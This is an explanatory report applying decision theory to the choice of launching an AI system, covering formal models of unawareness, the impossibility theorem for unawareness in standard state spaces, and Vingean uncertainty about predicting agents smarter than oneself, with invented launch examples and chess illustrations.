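# Unawareness and the unpredictability of smarter agents in the decision to launch AI

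## What decision theory needs to know before a launch

Decision theory is the formal study of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. Most of the economists, statisticians and philosophers who use it start from the same model. A person lists the options and the ways the world might be, works out what each option would lead to in each case, and picks the option whose possible results, weighted by probability, are best. This assumes that the person can write the lists. For about thirty years, a small group of economists and computer scientists, joined more recently by philosophers, has studied people who can't, because they have never thought of some possibility that bears on the choice. This is usually called unawareness.

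Developers of AI systems face a choice of this kind whenever they decide whether to launch a system or wait. Launching a system means releasing it, or starting to run it in a way that affects the world. Developers may overlook possibilities, as anyone may, and if the system is more capable than they are, it may also act in ways they had no means of predicting.

### The decision table

Leonard Savage, the statistician whose 1954 book gave decision theory its modern form, explained it with the example of a cook making an omelette. *States of the World and the State of Decision Theory* (Machina, 2003) retells the example. The cook has broken five eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The cook's choice and the condition of the egg together determine the result. A rotten egg in the bowl ruins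 the other five, while using the saucer only adds some washing up.

The two conditions of the egg are states. A state is a way the world might be that, together with the chosen option, determines what happens. The state space is the set of all states the decision maker considers. An outcome is what results from an option in a given state, described as fully as the decision requires.

A launch decision fits the same format. The numbers in this example are pure invention.

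| | The system would bring a large benefit if launched (probability 0.875) | The system would do serious harm if launched (probability 0.125) |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | +10 | −30 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

Machina requires that states exclude one another, that together they cover everything that could happen, and that their probabilities not depend on the option chosen. "The system does harm" would fail the last requirement, because waiting prevents the harm. Adding "if launched" fixes this, because whether the system would do harm if launched doesn't depend on what the developer decides.

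The figures in the cells are utilities, a measure of how much the decision maker values each outcome, with waiting set at zero. The expected utility of an option $a$ is the sum of its utilities across the states, each multiplied by the probability of that state:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} P(s)\,U(a,s)$$

The expected utility of launching is 0.875 × 10 + 0.125 × (−30) = 8.75 − 3.75 = 5, and that of waiting is 0, so a developer who maximises expected utility launches. With these utilities, launching remains the better choice until the probability of harm reaches 0.25, twice the figure in the table.

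*Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson's short philosophical book on reasoning with unknown possibilities, gives two standard arguments for maximising expected utility. One is that over a long enough run of similar choices, the average result will almost certainly come close to the expected utility. This has little force for a launch that happens once. The more prominent argument appeals to consistency. If a person's ranking of options meets certain conditions (for example, that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), mathematicians can show that the person ranks options as though maximising expected utility.

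But consistency concerns only what is already in the table. People can check their preferences for inconsistencies and repair them, but no one can find a missing state by checking the list of states. Steele and Stefánsson raise this difference as a challenge to their own project.

The analysis therefore depends heavily on two assumptions. *Savage's Theorem under changing awareness* (Dietrich 2018) states them as Savage's ideal: outcomes capture everything that ultimately matters, and states capture everything that influences the outcomes. For the launch table, this means that the two columns cover every way things could go, and that the developer has specified the results valued at +10 and −30 in every respect that matters.

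Listing every possible state is a lot to ask. Schipper's *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who defined a state as a description so complete that anyone who knew it to be true would know the consequences of every action. Machina reports that some people think it is impossible to guarantee an exhaustive list. In his example, a cook making a six-egg omelette finds that the sixth egg is hollow, and so has neither a six-egg omelette nor a ruined bowl. For people who have reason to expect surprises, the best Machina can offer is to add a last column to the decision table, headed "none of the above", with a very ill-defined consequence.

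The assumption about outcomes can fail even when the decision table lists every state. *Types of uncertainty* (Bradley and Drechsler 2014) uses the term "option uncertainty" for not knowing exactly what consequence an option has in each state. A developer might be right that the system would bring a large benefit and still have only a vague idea of what else it would do.

### Risk, ambiguity and unawareness

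The launch table describes a decision under risk, in which the developer knows the possible states and has a probability for each. Machina remarks that probabilities are seldom given outside the gambling hall.

Under ambiguity the developer knows the states but has no single set of probabilities for them. In Daniel Ellsberg's classic example from 1961, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people prefer a bet that pays $100 if a red ball is drawn to one that pays $100 if a black ball is drawn. Most also prefer a $100 bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". The first preference makes sense only if red is more probable than black, and the second only if black is more probable than red, so no assignment of probabilities fits both. People seem to be avoiding bets whose odds they don't know. In the launch case, suppose the developer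 knows only that the probability of harm is between 0.05 and 0.4. The expected utility of launching then ranges from 8 to −6, so it no longer determines whether to launch.

Ellsberg's subjects know that the ball will be red, black or yellow. A subject who had never considered that the ball might be green would be unaware of that possibility. Unawareness differs from doubt, because someone who thinks a green ball very unlikely still gives it a small probability, which enters the calculation. The unaware subject has assigned it no probability, and their probabilities for the other colours already add up to one.

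Steele and Stefánsson count a person as aware of a possibility if the person could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Under this broad definition, early industrialists were unaware of global warming, which was well beyond the science of their day, and an absent-minded person can be unaware of something they know perfectly well. Dietrich reserves the word "radical" for cases where the person could not have imagined the possibility even in principle. A checklist or a second reader may catch an oversight, but is little help with a possibility for which nobody yet has the concept.

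In an intermediate condition, awareness of unawareness, a person knows or suspects that the list is incomplete without knowing what is missing. Bradley and Drechsler describe much the same condition as state space uncertainty, which is being unsure how to construct an exhaustive set of states. They treat it as different in kind from uncertainty about which listed state is the true one. An unaware developer computes 5 and launches with no reason to hesitate, while one who is aware of being unaware has a reason to hesitate but nothing definite to write in the extra column. Steele and Stefánsson point out that people who suspect a gap can still run experiments likely to expose it, and can plan how they will respond if they find one.

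Different fields use different terms for closely related ideas. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) list "unforeseen contingencies", "unawareness" and "unknowledge" from economics, the "small worlds problem" from decision theory and "bolts from the blue" from management.

### How a list grows: the moth and the prickly pear

Steele and Stefánsson's main example is a conservationist who cares only about getting rid of weeds and pests. Prickly pear, a cactus foreign to the area, has spread. She can release a moth that may eat it, or go on paying people to uproot it by hand. Her table looks like this:

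| | The moth eats the pear if released | The moth fails to eat the pear if released |
|---|---|---|
| Release the moth | Pear eradicated | Pear thriving, resources wasted |
| Carry on uprooting | Pear thriving | Pear thriving |

She can put probabilities and utilities into this table and do everything the theory requires. But then she sees a moth land on a native plant, and it occurs to her that the moth might become a pest itself. Her table doesn't include that possibility. She has also overlooked options, such as a targeted chemical or a different biological control.

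Awareness growth means coming to consider a possibility one had not considered before. It takes two basic forms. Expansion adds a possibility that is incompatible with every one already listed. Refinement splits a listed possibility into more detailed ones. The moth can illustrate either, depending on what the conservationist had in mind when she wrote her columns. If "the moth eats the pear" left open what else the moth might eat, her discovery is a refinement that splits the column into "eats the pear and becomes a pest" and "eats the pear and does not". If she had assumed that the moth would be harmless elsewhere, the discovery is an expansion, because both of her columns describe a world with a harmless moth and a pest fits in neither.

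Steele and Stefánsson give clearer examples. A tenant deciding whether to buy a flat has considered only that the rent might rise, stay the same or fall. Learning that the landlord might sell is an expansion, because a flat that is off the rental market has no rent. Learning that interest rates might change is a refinement, because it divides the cases in which the tenant buys.

The same question applies to the word "harm" in the launch table. If the developer meant any serious harm, a danger discovered later only refines the right-hand column, but the −30 must have been some sort of average over harms that nobody had told apart, and there is no particular reason to expect that average to be right. If the developer meant one specific harm, the −30 may be a good estimate of it, but the new danger needs its own column.

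A decision made with an incomplete list of possibilities can still turn out well. In Australia in the 1920s the moth did eradicate the cactus, though other introduced species caused trouble there. The missing possibilities can also be benefits. Steele and Stefánsson note that nobody involved in building Iceland's first hydropower plant in 1904 was thinking about the climate. The people who chose water over imported coal were therefore unaware of one of the best reasons for their choice.

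### Where the list of states comes from

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski 2025, revised May 2026) starts from the fact that the decision maker must specify the state space in advance. The two economists write that decision theory studies choice among "known unknowns" and that the state space expresses what the decision maker knows about the possible states.

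An incorrect list of possible states can lead to mistakes even before anyone assigns probabilities. The usual first step in a decision is to discard dominated options. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one, and there is near-consensus that nobody should choose a dominated option. But this comparison covers only the states on the list. Dominitz and Manski observe that if the state space is too small, the decision maker wrongly classifies some options as dominated, and if it is too large, the decision maker wrongly keeps options that should be discarded.

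In the launch example, deleting the harm column leaves only one state, in which launching beats waiting, so waiting is ruled out without anyone having weighed the odds. Now suppose both columns stay, and the developer could also launch with an emergency team standing by, which lowers the payoff by 1. If the team can do nothing about the harm the developer has foreseen, this option is worth 9 in the benefit column and −31 in the harm column, so plain launching dominates it. Yet the team might be worth a great deal in a third state that the developer hasn't listed. Any precaution that helps only in unlisted states will lower the payoff in every listed one, and a decision maker who starts by removing dominated options will reject it.

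The opposite mistake is to include every state that anyone could describe. Then hardly any option dominates another, so the table gives almost no guidance. Dominitz and Manski use "nihilism" for disregarding credible information and "incredible certitude" for the opposite error, holding a strong belief with no credible foundation.

Changing the decision rule doesn't help with this problem. Maximin (choosing the option with the best worst case) and minimax regret (choosing the option whose largest shortfall from the best available is smallest) don't require probabilities, but they still compare options only across the listed states.

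According to Dominitz and Manski, abstract decision theorists have said nothing about how a person should choose the state space and have treated the choice as entirely subjective. Bayesian statisticians use the term "credible set" for a group of states that together have high probability. But a credible set is defined only within a state space already fixed, and any state outside that space has zero credibility from the start, so statisticians can't use it to judge which of two candidate spaces is better.

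Dominitz and Manski suggest that intelligence is a general ability to specify a realistic state space, one that avoids both certitude and nihilism. In their view, calculating faster doesn't make a system more intelligent, just as an abacus isn't more intelligent than its user. They admit that their definition moves the vagueness from "intelligence" to "realistic". Even so, it suggests a way out of the developer's difficulty, because a new system that was better than people at specifying state spaces could help specify the one for its own launch.

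Dominitz and Manski doubt that present AI can do this better than people, and their reasons concern missing data. In an American election poll of May 2024, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people approached had responded. Without assumptions about the people who didn't respond, a pollster can conclude only that his support lay between 0.7% and 99.4%. Assuming that they resembled the respondents reduces the state space to a single member, 54.4%, but that assumption has little support. Dominitz and Manski find that published machine-learning research generally makes this kind of assumption and fills the gaps with invented values. They found no published work in the field that used weaker assumptions and accepted a range as the answer.

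That is a fair complaint about a statistical habit. They also count extrapolation from one population to another as a missing-data problem, so the complaint is relevant to launches, where a developer extrapolates from pre-launch tests to behaviour in the world. It is weaker evidence about whether an AI system could draw up a good list of states, because their argument rests on the methods that machine-learning researchers publish, and they did not ask any system what a launch plan had overlooked. They limit their conclusion to the current machine-learning architecture and say it would be foolhardy to rule out a future form of AI that does better.

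A developer faces two obstacles to completing the table. The first is unawareness. The table may lack a column, or a cell may omit something important, because nobody has thought of it. The second is that a capable AI system, unlike the moth, can plan. It chooses its actions after the launch, and the outcome depends on what it chooses. To be complete in Arrow's sense, a state would have to include what the system would do in every situation it might meet, and people less capable than the system would have to write that down in advance. They may be fairly confident of what it will achieve but unable to predict its actions, a combination known as Vingean uncertainty. It may also have options they could not have thought of.

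## Formal models of possibilities a person has not thought of

The first obstacle to modelling unawareness was economists' standard description of knowledge, in which anyone who does not know the answer to a question has at least thought of the question.

### Knowing that one does not know

The standard description starts from the set Ω of all states. An event is a set of states, so "the system would do serious harm if launched" is the event containing every state in which that sentence is true. For each state ω there is a set P(ω), the states a person regards as possible when ω is the true one. The person knows an event E when every state in P(ω) belongs to E. The knowledge operator K collects the states in which that happens:

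$$K(E) = \{\omega \in \Omega : P(\omega) \subseteq E\}$$

The sign ¬ stands for "all the other states", so ¬K(E) is the event that the person does not know E.

Suppose the invented launch example also includes the possibility that users would come to depend on the system so heavily that nobody could withdraw it. Harm and dependence can each occur with or without the other, so there are four states. The developer has no evidence about either, and in every state she regards all four as possible. Let D be the event that users would become dependent. She doesn't know D in any state, so ¬K(D) = Ω. Everything she regards as possible lies inside Ω, so K(¬K(D)) = Ω as well, which means that in every state she knows that she doesn't know D. The model can describe a developer who has thought about dependence and has no answer, but it cannot represent one who has never thought about it.

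This property, which logicians call negative introspection, means that anyone who doesn't know something knows that they don't know it. It holds in every standard economic model, where P sorts the states into separate groups and a person learns only which group contains the true state. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, give a case where it fails. The economist Oliver Hart planned a house without foreseeing that city regulations might forbid him to put the driveway where he wanted it. He didn't know about the regulations, and it would be absurd to say he knew that he didn't know.

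In 1994 Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini used this failure to define unawareness. A person is unaware of an event if she doesn't know it and doesn't know that she doesn't know it. Under negative introspection nobody is ever unaware of anything, so an economist who wants to model unawareness has to relax the conditions on P.

Dekel and colleagues try this on a Sherlock Holmes story. The dog barks if a man breaks in, and the cat howls if a strange dog does. On a quiet night Holmes infers that nobody came. Watson misses the meaning of the silence and still regards all three states (man, dog, nobody) as possible. He doesn't know that a man broke in. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know it, because he regards the state with the man as possible, and in that state he would know. These two gaps in his knowledge look like unawareness of the man, but he has both only in the quiet state. "Watson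 is unaware of the man" and "nobody came" are therefore the same event in the model. Watson is aware of that event, so the model makes him aware of his own unawareness.

### The impossibility theorem

Could a cleverer choice of P do better? To find out, Dekel and colleagues introduced an unawareness operator U, where U(E) is the set of states in which the person is unaware of E. They didn't construct U from K. They allowed any operator that meets three conditions:

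- *Plausibility*: U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)). Someone unaware of an event doesn't know it and doesn't know that she doesn't know it. This is Modica and Rustichini's definition, kept only as a minimum requirement.
- *KU introspection*: K(U(E)) = ∅. Nobody knows, of a specific event, that she is unaware of it.
- *AU introspection*: U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). Someone unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.

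Another condition, *necessitation*, concerns only knowledge. It requires that K(Ω) = Ω, which means that a person always knows whatever is true in every state, such as "users either would or would not become dependent". Any K that comes from sets P(ω) satisfies this condition, because P(ω) always lies inside Ω.

These four conditions leave nothing for anyone to be unaware of. Take any event E.

1. By KU introspection, K(U(E)) = ∅, so its complement ¬K(U(E)) is the whole space Ω.
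2. By necessitation, K(Ω) = Ω, so K(¬K(U(E))) = Ω and ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ∅.
3. Plausibility, applied to the event U(E), gives U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ∅.
4. By AU introspection, U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) = ∅.

In the launch case, if the developer is unaware of dependence, she must also be unaware of that unawareness. Plausibility then requires that she not know that she doesn't know about her unawareness. But in every state, she doesn't know about her unawareness, and necessitation guarantees that she knows whatever is true in every state, so she does know that she doesn't know about it.

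Necessitation is the obvious assumption to drop. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that someone with real gaps in awareness violates necessitation anyway, so it can't count against the standard model, and proposes a revised version that allows unawareness. Dekel and colleagues had already shown that dropping necessitation creates a serious problem if we keep monotonicity, the assumption that whoever knows an event also knows whatever it implies. The remaining conditions still put U(E) inside ¬K(Ω), and by monotonicity anyone who knows anything knows Ω, so a developer who is unaware of one thing knows nothing at all.

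Dropping monotonicity too isn't enough. Dekel and colleagues think that someone aware of dependence should at least know the trivial truths about it, such as that dependence implies dependence. They call this requirement weak necessitation. In a standard model every trivial truth is the same event, Ω, so under weak necessitation a developer who fails to know Ω can't be aware of anything. Anyone who keeps a standard state space and their three conditions on unawareness has to give up weak necessitation as well.

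They attribute the problem to two assumptions in the standard model. The first, *real states*, is that every sentence is either true or false in every state. The second, *event sufficiency*, is that if two sentences are true in exactly the same states, a person who knows one knows the other, and a person who is unaware of one is unaware of the other.

The philosophers Fritz and Lederman argue in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) that the theorem doesn't rule out unawareness in standard models. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) explains that, on their view, the three conditions on unawareness need to hold only in a distinguished set of states, and the person may also regard states outside that set as possible. The proof then fails at its first step, because K(U(E)) is guaranteed to be empty only within the distinguished set. Its complement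 may therefore not be all of Ω, so necessitation no longer applies.

This works formally, but it has the odd consequence that the developer can be unaware of dependence only if she considers possible some state in which she knows that she is unaware of dependence. Fritz and Lederman distinguish three notions of awareness and allow that standard spaces may not adequately model one of them. Fukuda (2021) instead studies models that violate AU introspection.

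### Fagin and Halpern's list of sentences

Ten years earlier, the computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern published a model to which the theorem doesn't apply. Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, describes their model alongside the later economic ones. Fagin and Halpern keep the states and the sets P(ω), and add to each state a list of the sentences the person is aware of there. A person *implicitly* knows a sentence if it is true in every state she regards as possible. She *explicitly* knows it if it is also on her list.

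In the launch example, the developer regards all four states as possible. Her list contains every sentence about harm and about her own knowledge of harm, but none that mentions dependence. "There would be harm or there would not" and "there would be dependence or there would not" are both true in all four states, so she implicitly knows both, but she explicitly knows only the one about harm. Event sufficiency fails because the two sentences are true in the same states and she is aware of only one of them.

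The list can contain any sentences, which makes the model very flexible. In *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, Halpern and Rêgo mention that it could contain the sentences whose truth a person can work out in a given time. Chess players who understand every legal move would then still be unaware of most of the consequences. Halpern and Rêgo observe that experts exploit this by steering opponents who are short of time into positions that are hard to analyse.

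Economists usually restrict the list in two ways. They assume that a person knows what she is aware of, and that she is aware of a complex sentence exactly when she is aware of all the basic sentences in it. Schipper warns that the second assumption can fail, because people can have every piece of a thought without connecting them. Under this assumption, a developer who knew about each of two faults but never considered what they would do together would still count as aware of the combination.

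Schipper mainly objects to implicit knowledge. In the launch example, the developer implicitly knows, in every state, that she is unaware of dependence. He compares this to Isaac Newton claiming to know the theory of relativity while regretting that he isn't aware of it. Only explicit knowledge can guide a decision, so implicit knowledge is best read as a device the modeller uses.

### Heifetz, Meier and Schipper's rich and poor spaces

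Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, a draft of a paper they published in 2006, replace the single state space with several. They order the spaces by how much each can express, and a less aware person reasons in a poorer one. For the launch, two spaces are enough. Deleting every mention of dependence turns each state of the rich space into a state of the poor one:

| State in the rich space | Its counterpart in the poor space |
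|---|---|
| Harm and dependence | Harm |
| Harm without dependence | Harm |
| Dependence without harm | No harm |
| Neither | No harm |

The true state is one of the four in the rich space. Whichever it is, the developer considers only two states possible, "harm" and "no harm". Both belong to the poor space, which doesn't represent dependence.

An event now contains states only from spaces whose vocabulary can express it. The event "harm" contains the poor state "harm" and the two rich states that correspond to it. The event D, dependence, contains only two states, both rich, because the poor space has no vocabulary for dependence. The negation of D contains only the other two rich states. The poor states therefore lie in neither D nor its negation, so the assumption of real states fails.

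A person is aware of an event if the states she regards as possible are described in a vocabulary that can express it. The developer is aware of harm and knows that she doesn't know whether it would occur. She is unaware of dependence in every state of the rich space, so U(D), the event that she is unaware of dependence, is the entire rich space.

In this model, the proof of the impossibility theorem fails when it takes the negation of K(U(D)). K(U(D)) is still empty, because U(D) contains only rich states and the developer regards only poor ones as possible. But its negation is the rich space alone, not the two spaces together. The developer doesn't know that event either, for the same reason, so U(U(D)) isn't empty and there is no contradiction. Necessitation still holds, since she always knows the event consisting of both spaces. Heifetz and colleagues could therefore claim that their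 model combines strong properties of knowledge with every requirement on unawareness that anyone had proposed by then.

The same three economists later added probabilities. Suppose an outside analyst gives the four rich states, in the order of the table, probabilities of 0.1, 0.025, 0.2 and 0.675. A developer whose beliefs match the analyst's on every event she can express will give harm a probability of 0.1 + 0.025 = 0.125 and no harm 0.875, as in the original launch table. She launches on an expected utility of 5. The analyst gives harm the same probability but can value the cases with dependence separately, and so may reach a different decision.

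This construction suits refinement because every state in the rich space must have a counterpart in the poor space. It suits expansion less well, because the state that expansion adds has no counterpart there.

The two models look very different, but Schipper reports that Halpern and Rêgo proved them equally expressive under the economists' usual restrictions. Anything about knowledge and awareness that can be described in one model can be described in the other. The main ways around the theorem compare as follows.

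| Approach | What it drops or weakens |
|---|---|
| Fagin and Halpern (1988) | Event sufficiency |
| Heifetz and colleagues | Real states |
| Fritz and Lederman | The demand that the conditions on unawareness hold in every state |
| Fukuda (2021) | AU introspection |
| Rathke | Necessitation, in its usual form |

### Suspecting a gap without being able to name it

Under KU introspection, the developer can't know that she is unaware of dependence in particular, but she can know that she is unaware of *something*. Halpern and Rêgo give the example of a family doctor who sends a patient to an oncologist. The doctor knows that the oncologist is aware of things that could help, but can't list them.

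To express this, Halpern and Rêgo extend Fagin and Halpern's logic with the phrase "there is some sentence such that". Write A for "is aware of" and X for "explicitly knows". Then

$$X(\exists x\, \neg A\,x)$$

means that the person knows there is some sentence x of which she is unaware. It can be true even though there is no particular x of which she knows that she is unaware.

Their original logic had a serious flaw. Under the standard assumptions, a person could be certain that her awareness was complete or certain that it was incomplete, but she could never be unsure. Every world in the model used the same language, and her list of sentences was the same in every world she regarded as possible, so the list covered the language in all of those worlds or in none of them. This makes the logic a poor model of a developer, who will usually be unsure whether the launch plan has missed anything.

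Halpern and Rêgo (2009), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited*, fix this by letting the language vary from world to world. Suppose the developer regards two worlds as possible. In one, the language contains only "harm", so there is nothing she is unaware of. In the other, it also contains a sentence q that isn't on her list. She is therefore unsure whether her list is complete. To her, q is only a label, and replacing it with another unused label would not change what she knows.

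Labels can still carry information. For example, a world with two unknown sentences differs from a world with one. The developer can also know that an outside evaluator is aware of something she isn't, and even that the evaluator knows it is true. Halpern and Rêgo suggest that when people have gathered enough partial information about such a thing, they invent a name for it and add it to their language, but they don't model this process.

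Machina's "none of the above" column works much like q. The logic gives the column a formal basis but supplies no probability or utility to fill it in. Karni and Vierø have proposed a utility for unknown consequences, and reverse Bayesianism is a rule for adjusting probabilities once q acquires a meaning.

### People with different gaps

A launch usually involves several people, who won't all have overlooked the same things. Schipper gives the example of the sale of a firm whose shares are worth $100. The owner knows of a possible lawsuit that would take $20 off each share, but has never thought of an innovation that might add $20. The buyer has thought of the innovation but not the lawsuit. With even odds on each, the owner values a share at $90 and the buyer values it at $110, so both want to trade at $100. Each also believes the other is indifferent to trading at that price, because each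 knows of only one of the two possibilities and assumes the other person hasn't thought of it.

Under standard assumptions, people who start from the same probabilities and differ only in the information they have received can't end up in this position. But a small cost can prevent the trade. If the buyer has to pay a tax of $1 a share, the owner can no longer think she is indifferent, since an indifferent buyer would refuse to trade. Heifetz and colleagues proved that, for people who start from the same probabilities, it can't be common ground that both sides strictly want to trade. So a trader's puzzling eagerness is a clue that he or she has thought of something the other has not. An evaluator's unexplained reluctance to approve a launch could be a similar clue.

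People who are aware of different possibilities may not be able to resolve the difference by talking. In *Do You Know What I Mean?*, Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin (2026) study what happens when a statement passes between people whose languages divide up the world differently. In their example, the speaker thinks about the price of oil in steps of 100 yuan (set equal to $15) and the listener in steps of $10. "Between ¥500 and ¥700" means $75 to $105, which the listener's language cannot express. The best available translations are an inner one, $80 to $100, which implies the original statement, and an outer one, $70 to $110, which the original implies. If the listener has probabilities for both, these are lower and upper bounds on the probability of the original statement, so the listener's unawareness of the speaker's categories leads to ambiguity about what they were told.

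In the launch example, suppose an evaluator who reasons in the rich space warns the developer of "harm with dependence". In the developer's language, the outer translation is "harm", and the inner translation is a contradiction, because nothing she can express guarantees dependence. She can conclude only that the probability of harm with dependence is between 0 and 0.125. If the evaluator warns only of dependence, the bounds are 0 and 1, so the developer learns nothing she can use.

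The problem is worse if the listener's language excludes a possibility altogether. Oil prices briefly went negative early in the Covid pandemic. If the yuan speaker allows for negative prices and the dollar speaker considers them impossible, then "below ¥200" has no outer translation, because no statement in dollars is broad enough to include it. Guerdjikova and colleagues represent the missing translation by a symbol for everything the listener can conceive of and possibly more. Their central result is that translations meeting their conditions exist exactly when both languages can describe parts of a single joint state space. They don't assume either speaker has access to that space.

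### Who can see the full space

In each of these models, the analyst has written down the possibility that the person in the model has not thought of. Dekel and colleagues identified the problem in 1998. In a standard model, the states are both the analyst's descriptions of the world and the agent's own, but an unaware agent's descriptions should be less complete. The later models separate these roles. Schipper regards the states in Fagin and Halpern's model as an outside analyst's descriptions, and remarks that if the buyer were shown the diagram of the share sale, she would presumably become aware of the lawsuit. The ordered spaces do better in one respect, because each poorer space is a model that the less aware person could have written herself, though the arrangement as a whole is still the analyst's.

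A developer deciding whether to launch has to do the analyst's work herself. If she could write out the rich space for her launch, she would be aware of dependence, and the poor space would no longer describe her. She can write only the poor space, plus a label like q for whatever may be missing. She cannot use the models to work out how likely it is that q stands for anything, so she needs evidence from outside them, and some may exist. Steele and Stefánsson point out that people apparently learn to recognise situations in which they are likely to overlook something. Schipper cites an argument by Grant and Quiggin that people should infer from their own and other people's past experience that they may be unaware of something now.

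## What can be predicted about an agent smarter than oneself

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote a story called "Bookworm, Run!" about a chimpanzee with artificially raised intelligence. He never wrote the sequel, about the first human to undergo the same change. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The moral, in Vinge's account, was that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them only as children or in disguise. *Vinge's Law*, a page on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment, quotes this account.

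The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky turned this into the rule that fictional characters can't be significantly smarter than their authors. Authors can get around the rule a little by choosing puzzles their characters can solve, planting useful objects in earlier chapters, decreeing that a clever-sounding plan works, or spending months on a problem that a character solves in seconds. A developer who launches an AI system can't choose which problems it will face or decree how its plans turn out.

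### Vinge's Principle

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in a domain too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. If one of its programmers could have predicted its move in every position, she could have made the same moves herself and played as well as it did. None of the programmers could play at that level, so none of them could predict all its moves.

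This argument is hard to fault, but it shows only that some of the programmer's predictions must be wrong, not how many. Any club player can predict that Deep Blue will recapture a queen. A good one might predict most of its moves in a game, and the few that the player misses may account for the entire difference in strength.

The argument also doesn't apply where people already know the best play, as in tic-tac-toe. But Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* points out that beating a human at tic-tac-toe involves more options than the game itself, because a human opponent can be bribed or distracted. A game is simple only if the players can do nothing except make legal moves, and few systems that developers launch are so tightly limited.

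Machine assistance is another exception. In a comment on the page about Vinge's Principle, a reader objects that a person could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its calculations on paper. That is true in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person examining one a second would need more than a thousand years to reproduce three minutes of its calculation. This is consistent with the principle, which concerns what people can predict without a machine.

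Developers can run a copy of a system before they launch it, an advantage they wouldn't have in predicting a clever person. But they see only what the copy does in the situations they give it. After the launch, the system may face other situations, including some caused by its own earlier actions. If the copy is free to affect the world, running it is already a launch. Many current systems also choose their outputs partly at random, so two runs can differ.

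### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes how people become less confident of a program's exact actions and more confident of the final outcome as the program becomes more capable. This seems contradictory, since the moves alone decide who wins a game of chess.

Arbital explores the puzzle with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. In each position, an observer assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make. If there are 20 legal moves and she has no idea which it will choose, she can give each 5%. RandomBlue then picks its move at random, with those probabilities. In any position, the observer considers a given move as likely from RandomBlue as from Deep Blue, yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

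We can use a much smaller game, invented for this report, to check that these beliefs are consistent. A player chooses left or right ten times. The rules determine a single winning sequence, but finding it takes more calculation than the observer can manage, so she considers all 1,024 sequences equally likely to win. Deep Blue can do the calculation. RandomBlue chooses using the observer's probabilities, so it tosses a coin each time.

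| The observer's probability that the player will | Deep Blue | RandomBlue |
|---|---|---|
| Go left on a particular turn | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Play a particular sequence of ten moves | 1/1,024 | 1/1,024 |
| Win | 1 | 1/1,024 |

The observer assigns Deep Blue and RandomBlue the same probability of making each move, and even of playing each complete sequence of moves. But she assigns them different probabilities of winning, because she knows that only Deep Blue's choices depend on which sequence wins, even though she doesn't know which sequence that is.

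She knows the rules, and the winning sequence follows from them, so she isn't missing information about the world. A logically omniscient person, who knows every consequence of what they know, would give the winning move a probability of 1 on every turn. RandomBlue draws its moves from those probabilities, so it would then win every time too, and the players would no longer differ.

Standard probability theory assumes logical omniscience, so it can't represent this kind of uncertainty. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, give the example of a box that contains an elaborate machine. A ball goes in at the top and comes out through one of two chutes. Under the standard theory, a person can be unsure which machine is in the box, but she can't know exactly which machine it is and still be unsure where the ball will come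 out. Yet anyone who has studied the plans of a complicated device may be in that position, as may a developer who has a complete copy of an AI system's code.

The observer should also interpret a surprising move differently depending on the player. Suppose she is 95% sure that left is the winning move, and the player goes right. If the player is Deep Blue, she should conclude that right was the winning move and that her own analysis was mistaken. If it is RandomBlue, the lottery has produced an unlikely result, and she should still be 95% sure that the move was a blunder. According to Arbital, the difference arises because Deep Blue makes a move only if it rates that move above all the others, including the one she thought best. An unexpected choice therefore probably means that Deep Blue has found something better than anything she saw.

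That conclusion depends on how sure she is that the player is competent. Suppose she starts out 90% sure that Deep Blue is working properly, and thinks that otherwise it is tossing a coin. A working Deep Blue would go right with probability 0.05 and a broken one with probability 0.5. After seeing it go right, her probability that it is working should be

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.5} \approx 0.47$$

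If we also allow for the small chance that a coin toss picked the winning move, the probability that the move was good is exactly one half. If she had started out 99% sure that it was working, the probability would be about 0.91. Similarly, people who see an AI system do something they don't understand can't tell a brilliant move from a malfunction without good evidence that the system is competent.

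### What games have shown

Chess organisations measure competence with a rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is $d$ points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

For equal players this gives 0.5. A gap of 400 points gives 0.91, and a gap of 800 gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Someone who knows only the two ratings can predict that the stronger player will take about 99 points from 100 games, without predicting any of the moves. The ratings are calculated from the results of earlier games, so the prediction extrapolates from those results and requires no insight into how either player thinks.

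Deep Blue is a weaker example of a predictable win than its fame suggests. It lost its first match against Kasparov 4–2 in 1996 and won the 1997 rematch by only 3½–2½, a score that corresponds to a rating advantage of about 58 points under Elo's formula. Its programmers knew it would try to win but had little basis for being sure it would succeed.

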